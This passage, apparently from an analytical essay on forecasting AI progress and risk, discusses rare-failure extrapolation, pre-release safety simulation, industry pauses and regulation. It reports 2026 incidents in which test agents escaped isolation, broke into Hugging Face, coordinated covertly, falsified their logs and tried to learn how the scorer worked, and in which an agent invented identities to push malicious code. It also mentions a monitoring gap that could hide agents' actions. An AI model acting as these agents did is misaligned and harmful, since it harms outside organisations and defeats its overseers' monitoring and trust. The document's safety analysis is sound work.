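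Forecasters get new data every year on the growth of computing and algorithms, and five years of it were enough to expose Cotra's largest error. But they get almost no data on how much computing a transformative system requires until one exists. Developers have already passed 10²⁴ operations, her low estimate based on a growing brain, without building such a system, so that estimate was too low if taken literally. More training runs could rule out the next few estimates in the same way, but they cannot show which of the remaining ones is right.

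## Rare behaviours and accidents of AI systems

It may take decades to learn whether a forecast of transformative AI was right, but developers find out within weeks how a newly released model behaves. A popular model gets so many requests that even a very rare failure will happen many times. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of that many requests beforehand, so a harmful behaviour may first appear after release.

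If testers run a model 10,000 times and it never does anything dangerous, its true rate of dangerous behaviour could still be about 3 in 10,000. A model with that rate has about a 5% chance of passing the test ((1 − 0.0003)^10,000 ≈ 0.05). Over 100 million uses, that rate would produce about 30,000 occurrences, though the true number could also be zero or anything in between.

By what statisticians call the rule of three, a system that goes n trials without a failure probably has a failure rate below 3/n. Showing that the rate is probably below one in 100 million uses would take 300 million trials without a failure. Testers therefore need a way to learn about failures that did not happen in the test.

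### Extending a small test with extreme value theory

A simple count of failures leaves out how likely each request is to produce a harmful answer. A model might refuse two requests for instructions to make a poison when each is tried once, yet over many attempts answer the first once in a hundred times and the second once in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the request's elicitation probability. They estimate it by sampling many answers to the same request or, with less computation, by calculating the probability that the model assigns to one particular harmful answer.

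Most of the danger comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger set of requests will usually contain worse ones. Let Q(n) be the level that only one request in n exceeds. Under fairly general conditions, extreme value theory shows that the largest values in big samples follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that one of these, the Gumbel distribution, describes the extremes of −ln(−ln p), where p is the elicitation probability. It follows that

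−ln Q(n) = A/n^k

They find the constants A and k from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. The formula has the same form as the one Krajewski and colleagues fitted to benchmark accuracy, but uses the number of requests instead of computing power.

For example, suppose one request in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has an elicitation probability above one in 10,000. Then −ln Q falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by a third again with each further tenfold increase in requests, the worst request in 10,000 should cause a failure about 0.2% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7% of the time. Running the original 1,000 requests once each would almost certainly have produced no failures.

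In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 requests for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues fitted the formula to between 100 and 1,000 of these requests and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Across four of Anthropic's models, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. But the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have missed by a factor of a thousand or more. The average absolute error was small, under 2 percentage points, but a tiny probability can still matter when a model answers billions of requests.

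A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the requests instead of focusing on the extremes, did worse. Its average error was 2.4 powers of ten, and it underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. For a safety team, underestimating the danger is much worse than overestimating it. The extreme-value method also gave better forecasts of the chance that a large deployment would produce at least one harmful answer. Starting from 1,000 requests, its forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with about 300 for the bell curve.

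These experiments mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. In a smaller test that counted any useful answer, the method correctly predicted three-quarters of the time whether the worst request would succeed in more than half of attempts. Jones and colleagues also had some success with multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. However, a model's answers may not match what it would do.

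The longest extrapolations covered about three powers of ten. Going from 1,000 requests to 100 million would cover five, and nobody has checked the method over that range. In the example above, it would give an estimate of about 30% for the worst request. If each tenfold increase reduced −ln Q by a quarter instead of a third, the estimate would be 11%, and if the reduction were two-fifths, it would be 49%. Such estimates are still useful, but only if the requests in use resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues assume that they do, but note that attackers may change their requests to suit the model and that customers may find new uses for it. Somebody must also specify the harmful behaviour beforehand.

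### Rates predicted before release

OpenAI has tested the assumption that real use resembles the test by comparing the rates of misbehaviour predicted before a model's release with the rates measured afterwards. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or lying about having used a tool. After release, the researchers ran the same checks on real conversations with the new model.

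Over three releases, the predicted rates were mostly within a factor of two to five of the observed rates. When a rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. However, on GPT-5.4, the only release for which the researchers fixed their predictions before seeing the results, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. As in the tournaments, assuming no change worked well because many rates hardly moved. The simulation was more accurate than that assumption for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed substantially.

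The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and observed 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of the gap to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Without those differences, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Calculator hacking was already a known problem by then.

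The behaviour was new in an earlier model, GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that their simulation would have revealed it before release. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the behaviour was fairly common. For GPT-5.4, they correctly predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would appear at a rate above about 3 in 100,000. A behaviour just below that limit would still occur about 3,000 times in 100 million conversations. Williams and colleagues say the method cannot be relied on to find the rarest failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

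Real conversations have another advantage over invented tests, because models can often distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently when tested. When Williams and colleagues had a model classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones. Extrapolating from traditional tests could therefore produce wrong predictions even if the tests used exactly the requests that users would later send.

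The method is hardest to apply to agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by running programs, editing files and using websites. If testers let an unreleased agent work on live systems, the test might cause the harm they want to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the systems' responses, and a third model could barely distinguish the results from real ones. They published this in July 2026, the same month that agents being tested at OpenAI attacked live systems.

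### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had disabled some safeguards to see the most the models could do, and ran them as agents in environments meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents reached the internet on 8 July and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July.

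OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel. About 700 of them joined the attack. Some finer details may change, because the investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on often unreliable AI systems to read the transcripts.

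Accounts of the agents' purpose have already changed. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking for the benchmark's answers in Hugging Face's datasets. METR found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but reasoned that those answers would be useless if an automated scorer checked how they had obtained them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's technical report, published the same day as METR's, still says they were looking for solutions online.

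OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident to an unusual combination of tasks that were impossible by mistake, models that kept trying for a very long time, and messages that drew other agents in. The internal model mainly responsible was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released model that played a smaller part, so nobody could have identified it as the more dangerous of the two from size alone. OpenAI also found that models could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this test when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. The rate from the test is therefore a poor guide to the rate in ordinary use.

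Most extrapolation from tests also assumes that one trial does not affect another, which was not true in this attack. Suppose 10,000 agents each have an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking an outside company. There is a 63% chance that at least one will do so, but practically no chance that 700 will. If the first can recruit the others, an attack by 700 becomes quite possible, even though the chance that any given agent starts one is unchanged. Taleb and his co-authors described the same difference between car crashes and infections. Counting how often single agents misbehave would not reveal whether one can recruit others.

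### What forecasters had expected

The clearest earlier forecasts come from Metaculus users. The table includes warnings that came true as well as those that did not, or have not yet.

| Event | When users answered | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant harm from an AI agent | 2023 | Median of May 2024 | Unresolved in November 2025 |
| Theft of over $10 million in intellectual property, attributed to an AI cyberattack, before 2025 | 2024 | 5% | No widely accepted case |
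| AI independently gains unauthorised access to another computer system before 2025 | December 2024 | 5% | No |
| The same event before 2033 | 2024 | 95% | Apparently yes, in 2026 |
| AI malfunction causes 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032 | January 2025 | 75% | Undecided |
| AI gains unauthorised access outside its designated environment | November 2025 | Median of November 2028 | Apparently 2026 |

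People had clearly foreseen this type of event. *Will a theft of >$10M of intellectual property be widely attributed*, a question from dschwarz and will_aldred, supplied the 5% forecast about theft and appeared beside the 95% forecast. Developers had also been isolating agents from the internet because the agents might do something harmful there.

Forecasters did worse on the date. In Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025), the median forecast was July 2028 when 14 people had answered. By November 2025, with 16 forecasters, the median had moved to November 2028, and the group gave only a 25% chance that the event would happen before April 2027. If the Hugging Face break-in counts under the question's rules, the event happened more than two years before the median date, and forecasters had given less than a 25% chance of it happening that early. It may have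 happened before the July break-in, because OpenAI's report describes an agent using somebody's exposed Hugging Face credentials during training in May.

These groups are very small, and their answers are not very consistent with each other. If the yearly chance of unauthorised access was constant, a 95% chance before 2033 implied a 50% chance by about September 2026, which would have been an excellent forecast. Either the forecasters expected the risk to rise over time, or the two questions had different forecasters or different rules.

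None of the Metaculus forecasts concerned the number of agents. OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a group of automated agents going on the offensive without authorisation. Even Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, who also wrote the biological anchors report, had expected something much smaller. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that after OpenAI's first announcement she still imagined a few agents getting out separately. She underestimated the scale of the attack even after she knew it had happened.

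Cotra was also wrong about the mechanism. She thought the agents were trying to get the answers, and had assumed that reports of them leaving each other notes were a misunderstanding. She did not expect agents to risk failing their own tasks to help the group, or to put so much work into falsifying their own records. Part of the mechanism was familiar, because OpenAI had studied for a decade how AI systems earn rewards in unintended ways. So specialists could have predicted that agents might cheat on a test, but Cotra's account suggests they would have expected a very different kind of cheating.

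### Unsanctioned actions in a British test

On 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data leaving one of its research systems. AISI had given AI agents a cybersecurity challenge and open internet access, with the developers' misuse filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created false identities to persuade the person in charge to accept it, but that person refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

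Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs, which by the rule of three is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 7%. AISI says it had never before seen agents try to manipulate real people in this way, but Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about a fifth of its runs. An unprecedented event can therefore be common once a new model is run under the right conditions.

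The overall rate of 8% is imprecise. Even if the runs were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 15%, and they were not fully independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. A different set of tests gives a much lower figure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in July and found three break-ins by Claude at outside organisations. That is about one in 47,000 runs, and a random sample of 10,000 would have had an 80% chance of missing all three.

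The two rates differ by a factor of almost 4,000, partly because Anthropic counted successful break-ins over many kinds of test while AISI counted attempted actions in one hard challenge. Neither rate applies to ordinary use. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or how far the agents treated the situation as fictional.

AISI had more warning than OpenAI. Its agents' unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI publicly admitted that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. By then, it would have been reasonable to expect another case soon from similar models under similar conditions. AISI had given its agents internet access so that they could download tools. It says it did not anticipate that they would use this access against real people, and that it had been too slow to revisit a risk judgment it had made for earlier models.

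AISI had not expected actions of this extent and severity either. It says that deception in pursuit of a goal had been "largely theoretical" until recently, so researchers had described the general idea, but nobody seems to have predicted publicly that an agent would invent several people to get its code accepted. Both incidents involved persistent agents and tasks that appeared impossible. But METR's account of how this had contributed at OpenAI did not appear until late August, and some of AISI's agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

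More cases emerged as people began looking for them. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second independent tester disclosed incidents on the same day as AISI. The cluster of reports in July and August may therefore reflect more searching as well as more capable models.

### Warnings in hindsight

The Institute for Security and Technology's title implies that people knew these incidents would happen. That is fair for the type of event, but less so if it suggests that the details were obvious, since Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger quoted in the newsletter Platformer, said readers would have dismissed the Hugging Face story as "too on the nose" if someone had posted it as fiction. After an accident, people remember the warning that matched it and forget the others, so any test of foresight has to count all the warnings.

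The 2023 forecast in the table is the kind of warning people tend to forget. Auto-GPT was an early program that let a language model pursue a goal through many steps without supervision. In Metaculus' *When will an agentized-LLM system like Auto-GPT be first reported* (2023), 43 forecasters gave a 75% chance that somebody would use such a system to do significant harm by January 2025. The question was still unresolved in November 2025. This may reflect a delay in judging it, but no case was clear enough to settle it promptly. Forecasters seem to have expected harm from agents too early in 2023 and unauthorised access too late in 2025, so a simple correction, such as always expecting accidents sooner, would not work.

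Two other forecasts in the table are weaker evidence than they appear. Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024) was almost guaranteed to resolve "no" because it opened only three weeks before its deadline. The forecast on Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* was a 75% chance of a much larger disaster than either incident of 2026. That is about 18% a year if the risk is spread evenly over seven years, so nearly two years without such a disaster hardly counts against the forecast.

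The signs inside OpenAI were more specific. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that the company missed several. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May, and one team noticed this and some forbidden internet access around the end of that month. On 27 June, a monitoring system raised an alarm about the same kind of activity, but the staff on duty decided the evaluation could continue.

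We can't easily judge how strong a warning the June alarm was without knowing how often similar alarms occur without a serious break-in. If there were 200 such alarms for every serious break-in, each would imply only a 0.5% chance that one would follow, however obvious the connection looked later. Outsiders cannot count these alarms. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the access that METR says independent researchers would need, including the ability to search training data for similar incidents.

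By 5 July, however, the evidence was much stronger, because OpenAI's staff had found that agents had taken control of a shared internal service. The staff fixed the flaws they had found and resumed the cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The agents reached the internet the next day. Somebody who knew all this on 7 July could reasonably have predicted another attempt within days, although perhaps not one that involved 700 agents. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not yet understand the significance of the messages. As with the MAUD Committee's estimate for the atomic bomb, the date became much easier to predict once the first steps had happened, but only for people who knew about them.

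In late August, Cotra made a new forecast that leading agents would probably be able to run secretly inside an AI company, and stay there, within six months. It runs to the end of February 2027 but covers only what agents will be able to do. If nobody has found agents running secretly by then, they may lack the ability, may not have tried, or may have hidden successfully. Cotra also judged the Hugging Face attack to be more than halfway from earlier cases of cheating to a full AI takeover, though there is no agreed scale for measuring that distance.

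## Whether drivers divide into controllable and uncontrollable

Whether agents will soon be able to run secretly inside an AI company depends partly on how well the company guards its computers. Much else that drives AI also depends on people's choices. Companies decide how much to spend, how much computing power to buy and when to release a model, and governments decide what to regulate. Discoveries, accidents and political shocks, however, happen at times nobody chooses. The strongest form of the argument is that routine progress is easier to forecast because it results from plans, so a forecaster who knows the plans can predict it, while rare developments come from causes that nobody plans.

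An early analysis by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, seems to fit this division, though its figures are now old. Raising a model's computing budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of its computer programs that worked from about 65% to about 75%. By the same formula, a budget of $1 billion would give 80% and a budget of $1 trillion only 90%. But the record was already above 90%, because people had found more inventive ways to use existing models. The formula covered the small gain from spending more but left out this larger one.

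### What planners separate

Scenario planners have used similar divisions for decades. Pierre Wack, who led scenario planning at Shell in the 1970s, separated "predetermined elements" from uncertainties. His example was heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, which makes floods downstream almost certain within days. Planners can include the predetermined elements in every scenario and vary only the uncertainties.

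In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND instead separated the policy levers a decision-maker controls from the uncertainties outside the decision-maker's control. The planner then looks for lever settings that work tolerably well however the uncertainties turn out. Planners therefore don't waste time designing policies to change things those policies can't affect.

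Wack divides drivers by whether people can predict them, while RAND divides them by whether people can control them. For example, people can predict the flood that follows a monsoon, even though nobody controls the monsoon. The argument about AI treats the two divisions as one. The table separates them, with OpenAI as the company in control and people outside it as the forecasters.

| | Outsiders can predict it fairly well | Outsiders can hardly predict it |
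|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI controls it** | Roughly how much computing power it will buy next year | Whether it will pause training or hold back a finished model |
| **OpenAI does not control it** | The continuing fall in the price of computing | When a rival will find a better way to train models |

Decisions can be hard to predict because outsiders don't see the evidence behind them. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI fully controlled the release, but a forecaster who had not seen the tests had little reason to expect the decision. Even OpenAI's managers could not have been sure of it until the results came in.

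### Whose control?

One organisation may control a driver that another cannot. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in November 2026 that his company had delayed the start of pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him explaining that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

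These gaps limit what a pause can achieve. If the leading company pauses for d months while its closest rival, g months behind, keeps going, the next capability is delayed by the smaller of d and g. With a three-month gap, a six-week pause delays it by six weeks, but a one-year pause delays it by only three months. If all the US companies paused together, the limit would be their lead over Chinese companies.

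In his September essay, Amodei hoped that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two" for safety research, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. By his own figures, a slowdown in the US alone would gain at most about a year, which helps explain why he also wants an agreement with China and tighter limits on the chips it can buy. The limit may be somewhat higher, because companies that are behind learn from those ahead and would also slow down if the leaders paused.

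An account published by Fudan University describes a proposal that works within this limit. Laboratories in several countries would stop together, but only if each could verify that the others had stopped, because a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without making the world much safer.

Planners always work for some organisation, and once they name it, they can list what it controls, as the RAND method requires. The division is therefore possible, but no single list will suit every organisation. A legislature can treat regulation as something it controls, for example, while a laboratory has to treat it as an outside uncertainty. Regulation is partly uncertain even for the legislature, because its members cannot be sure how the others will vote.

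### Whether money buys discoveries

The division treats spending and discovery as separate drivers, although companies spend money to make discoveries. Metaculus once drew up a tree of the drivers of AI progress with branches for computing, algorithms and data, and regulation appeared on all three. The algorithms branch listed both insight and the supply of talented researchers, which depends on education and immigration rules.

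Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, express the connection between spending and discovery in a model. It has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is METR's 50% time horizon. C is the computing used to train the model, and A measures how efficiently the algorithms use it. F converts the product of C and A into a time horizon. In the second equation, E is the computing that researchers use for experiments. The more they have, the faster the algorithms improve. β is positive, so each improvement is harder to find than the last.

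Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ/A^β. That rate can stay constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so in the long run A grows at λ/β times the rate of E. If F is a power law with exponent γ, and computing for training and for experiments grow at the same rate, then

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of computing

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and use a value of about 0.95 for λ/β, which makes the multiplier about 0.89. If computing grows fourfold a year, the time horizon should grow 3.4-fold, which matches METR's original doubling time of seven months. If computing only doubles each year, the time horizon should take twice as long to double, or 14 months. Nearly half of the effect comes through better algorithms, so in this model spending decisions also affect the pace of discovery.

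To check the model, Whitfill and colleagues looked at two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, that each used the same algorithms with different amounts of computing. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of computing over about four orders of magnitude. They do not consider this decisive, because it covers only two families and the line seemed to flatten at the top.

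They then used OpenAI's spending projections, under which computing grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. The table shows the delay compared with extending the old trend.

| Milestone | Delay from the slowdown |
|---|---|
| Tasks of one week, 50% reliability | 2 years |
| Tasks of one month, 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| Tasks of one month, 80% reliability | 7 years |

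The delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the growth they need falls after the slowdown. The delays also depend on the shape of F. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for diminishing returns to computing, the delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to the model had a smaller effect. With them included, halving the growth of computing reduced the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

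Progress may already be faster than the model predicts. One month of work is about two doublings longer than one week, so the trend that reaches one-month tasks in 2029 would reach one-week tasks in 2027 or 2028. According to Faisal's second-hand account, AI systems could do one-week tasks by November 2026, and the doubling time had fallen to 3.6 months. The model would produce that rate only if computing grew nearly fourteenfold a year, but Epoch AI estimates 3.6-fold growth. Either companies have increased their computing much faster than outsiders know, or something else is speeding up progress.

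That something may be AI itself. The model assumes that research is limited by computing power rather than the number of researchers, so it rules out a runaway in which AI systems improve their own software on a fixed supply of chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that such a runaway is plausible, because AI software has been improving faster than the research effort behind it has grown. It says that limited computing power for experiments and the months needed to train each new model would slow the process, but that researchers will probably find ways around both.

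The disagreement depends on the value of αλ/β, where α is the share of researchers in the work of improving algorithms. Suppose AI systems take over the research, and the amount of work they can do grows in proportion to A while computing stays fixed. In the version of Whitfill's model that includes researchers, progress then accelerates only if αλ/β is greater than 1. The appendix's values of 0.67 for α and 0.95 for λ/β give 0.64, so progress would gradually slow down. But these values come from one company with human researchers, and the true figure could be higher if better AI systems are also better researchers, not just more numerous.

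METR has since looked inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). One of Anthropic's founders said AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say by how much. METR also concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Anthropic redacted many details, so outsiders can't separate the effect of AI from that of more computing power.

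Funding changes only how often discoveries come. Nobody can order a particular discovery, and Popper's argument still applies to its content. Suppose more money doubles the yearly chance of an important new idea from 5% to 10%. The chance of at least one within ten years rises from 40% to 65%, which matters a great deal to a planner, but in any given year there is still a 90% chance that no such idea appears.

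### Accidents and chosen safeguards

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they are willing to hold it back. He therefore rejects the view that accidents are uncontrollable, although they seem to fit that category even more clearly. He also criticises the idea that building AI is like "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster.

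OpenAI's experience in September 2026 partly supports him. One of its research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and the company paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before it resumed training on 1 October. Each flaw could have led to an accident, and OpenAI reduced that risk by choosing to look for them.

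But OpenAI had already tightened its controls in August, after the Hugging Face attack, and the September incident happened anyway. METR and Redwood Research reported in October that an earlier review had found several other weaknesses. One of these could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

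A company chooses its safeguards but, as with research funding, only partly controls how well they work. It also doesn't choose its competitors' safeguards. If safeguards reduce the yearly chance of a serious accident from 40% to 10%, the chance of at least one within three years falls from 78% to 27%, but the date of the next accident is as hard to predict as before.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

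People who can choose may also react to forecasts. Popper called this the Oedipus effect, after the king whose father helped to fulfil a prophecy by trying to escape it. A forecast can instead help to prevent what it predicts. Forethought's researchers describe a possible runaway in AI progress partly "with the hope that we can change course if needed." If their warning leads people to prevent the runaway, it will look like a false alarm.

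Amodei's September essay contains a forecast of this kind. According to The Indian Express, he warned that within 6 to 12 months, powerful AI agents with harmful goals could create lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If nothing like this has happened by September 2027, that alone will not show whether he was wrong or companies heeded his warning.

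It might seem that no public forecast could then be correct. In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that one usually can be, provided that people's reactions change smoothly with the forecast. Suppose an accident has a 30% chance if nobody publishes a forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast leads companies to take precautions that lower the risk by half a point. If the forecast is q, the true chance is

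p = 30% − q/2

If a forecaster publishes 30%, the forecast will be wrong because the precautions will reduce the chance to 15%. The accurate forecast to publish is 20%, because the precautions will then reduce the chance by 10 percentage points, from 30% to 20%.

If people instead react all at once, every possible forecast can turn out wrong. Suppose the government acts only if the published forecast is 25% or more, and its action cuts the risk from 30% to 10%. Any forecast of 25% or more brings the risk down to 10%, and any lower forecast leaves it at 30%, so no forecast matches the risk that results. Regulation tends to work more like this than like a gradual adjustment, because a law either passes or doesn't.

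Forecasts of routine progress also influence behaviour. Chip companies used Moore's law as a target, which helped to keep it true. An AI company that expects larger models to perform better buys more computing power, and the models do perform better. The effect probably makes routine forecasts more accurate and warnings of disaster less accurate, because people usually want progress to continue and disasters not to happen. This gives some support to the common view that rare developments are harder to predict, but the reason has little to do with rarity.

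### A difference of degree

The objections rule out a sharp boundary between controllable and uncontrollable drivers, but a planner may need only that some drivers respond to intervention much more than others. For example, people have a little influence on both the height of a river and the date of an earthquake, yet a city is right to build dams to control the river and stronger houses to withstand the earthquake.

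A planner can measure how controllable a driver is by estimating how far a given action would change the probability of an outcome. If Anthropic decides to delay training, the probability that its own model starts training in November falls from nearly 100% to nearly zero. The probability that some company will build a comparable model by the end of 2027 changes much less, perhaps hardly at all. Anthropic's influence over the probability of an accident inside the company would fall somewhere between the two. Ranking drivers this way keeps what is useful about the division and makes the planner specify which organisation is acting and which outcome it wants to change.

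This defence works for planning but not for the claim about prediction, because a driver can respond strongly to one organisation's choices and still be very hard for everyone else to predict.

### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, AI companies made an unusual number of decisions to slow down. By August, the technology writer M.G. Siegler thought the most advanced work seemed "sort of paused", although the companies had not formally agreed to stop (Siegler, 2026, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*). The table lists the main decisions.

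| Decision | When it became public | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training after the Hugging Face attack | 18 August | Two weeks |
| Anthropic pauses its riskier training environments | 31 August | Several weeks |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | Late September | Until 1 October |
| OpenAI shelves the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | Version 6.2 came out by late November |
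| Anthropic delays pretraining of its next model | 26 October | At least six weeks |

Axios reported the first pause, and Anthropic itself announced its August measures. *AI #196*, a newsletter by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, mentions the release of version 6.2.

All five were decisions that one company controlled, yet each was as hard to foresee as the event that prompted it. If control and predictability went together, these should have been among the easier events to predict. Both of OpenAI's training pauses followed accidents, so nobody could have predicted when the pauses would happen without also predicting when the accidents would. The shelved release depended on the results of internal tests.

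By contrast, Amodei says that no safety or security incident caused Anthropic's delay in pretraining. Careful readers could have learned of the delay five weeks before his essay made headlines. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of Anthropic, points out that on 26 October, in a document for investors, the company had disclosed a delay of "more than a month".

The same post objects that outsiders can't verify the delay, because only Anthropic knows the original date and only Anthropic will decide when its security is good enough. This seems fair, although the author accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk. Forecasters face the same problem, because outsiders may be unable to check whether a company has slowed down.

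Even a real six-week delay would be hard to see in the data. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow by about 30% in six weeks, far less than the margin of error in METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) also notes that smaller research projects continued during the pause, which will make up for some of the lost time. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if its security was not good enough by January.

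### Companies, Congress and the president

The companies' position on a slowdown changed quickly. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress so that work on safety could keep up. The four biggest laboratories, which rarely agree on anything, endorsed a slower pace within "nine startling hours", according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Each laboratory controlled its own statement, but the combined effect was close to a political shock.

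They could not easily act on the agreement. According to the Chinese version of UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, competitors who agree to slow down together may be breaking laws against collusion, and OpenAI asked members of Congress whether it would be legal. A joint slowdown is therefore a driver that no company controls, although each company controls its own decision to slow down. A law could change this.

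At the end of 2026, nobody in Washington could say with much confidence whether there would be a federal AI law in 2027 or what it would require, even though the strong version of the division treats regulation as something people can plan. President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, and Republicans in Congress have mostly followed him. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects this to change when Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, though the White House may still resist any bill. Trump could veto it, and Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override him. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes a bill from Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders that would go much further than Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants, by permanently banning superintelligent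 AI.

Amodei's November essay proposes rules that would give the government more control. The rules, listed in La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, include a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to build its successor. Regulators could also block the training or release of models above certain capability levels until their safeguards were good enough. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day waiting period as an experiment.

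OpenAI replied on the same day with a proposal for flexible limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. It suggested measuring this by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. In the earlier scaling example, the loss fell from 2.58 to 1.91, so the perplexity would fall from about 13 to about 7. One advantage of limiting perplexity is that developers can predict it before they train a model. But OpenAI's chief scientist admits that laboratories calculate it differently, which makes comparison hard. Like the loss, perplexity is also an average that can hide a dangerous ability, so a limit could hold progress to a predictable pace and still fail to prevent the surprises it was meant to stop.

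### Forecasts with an "if"

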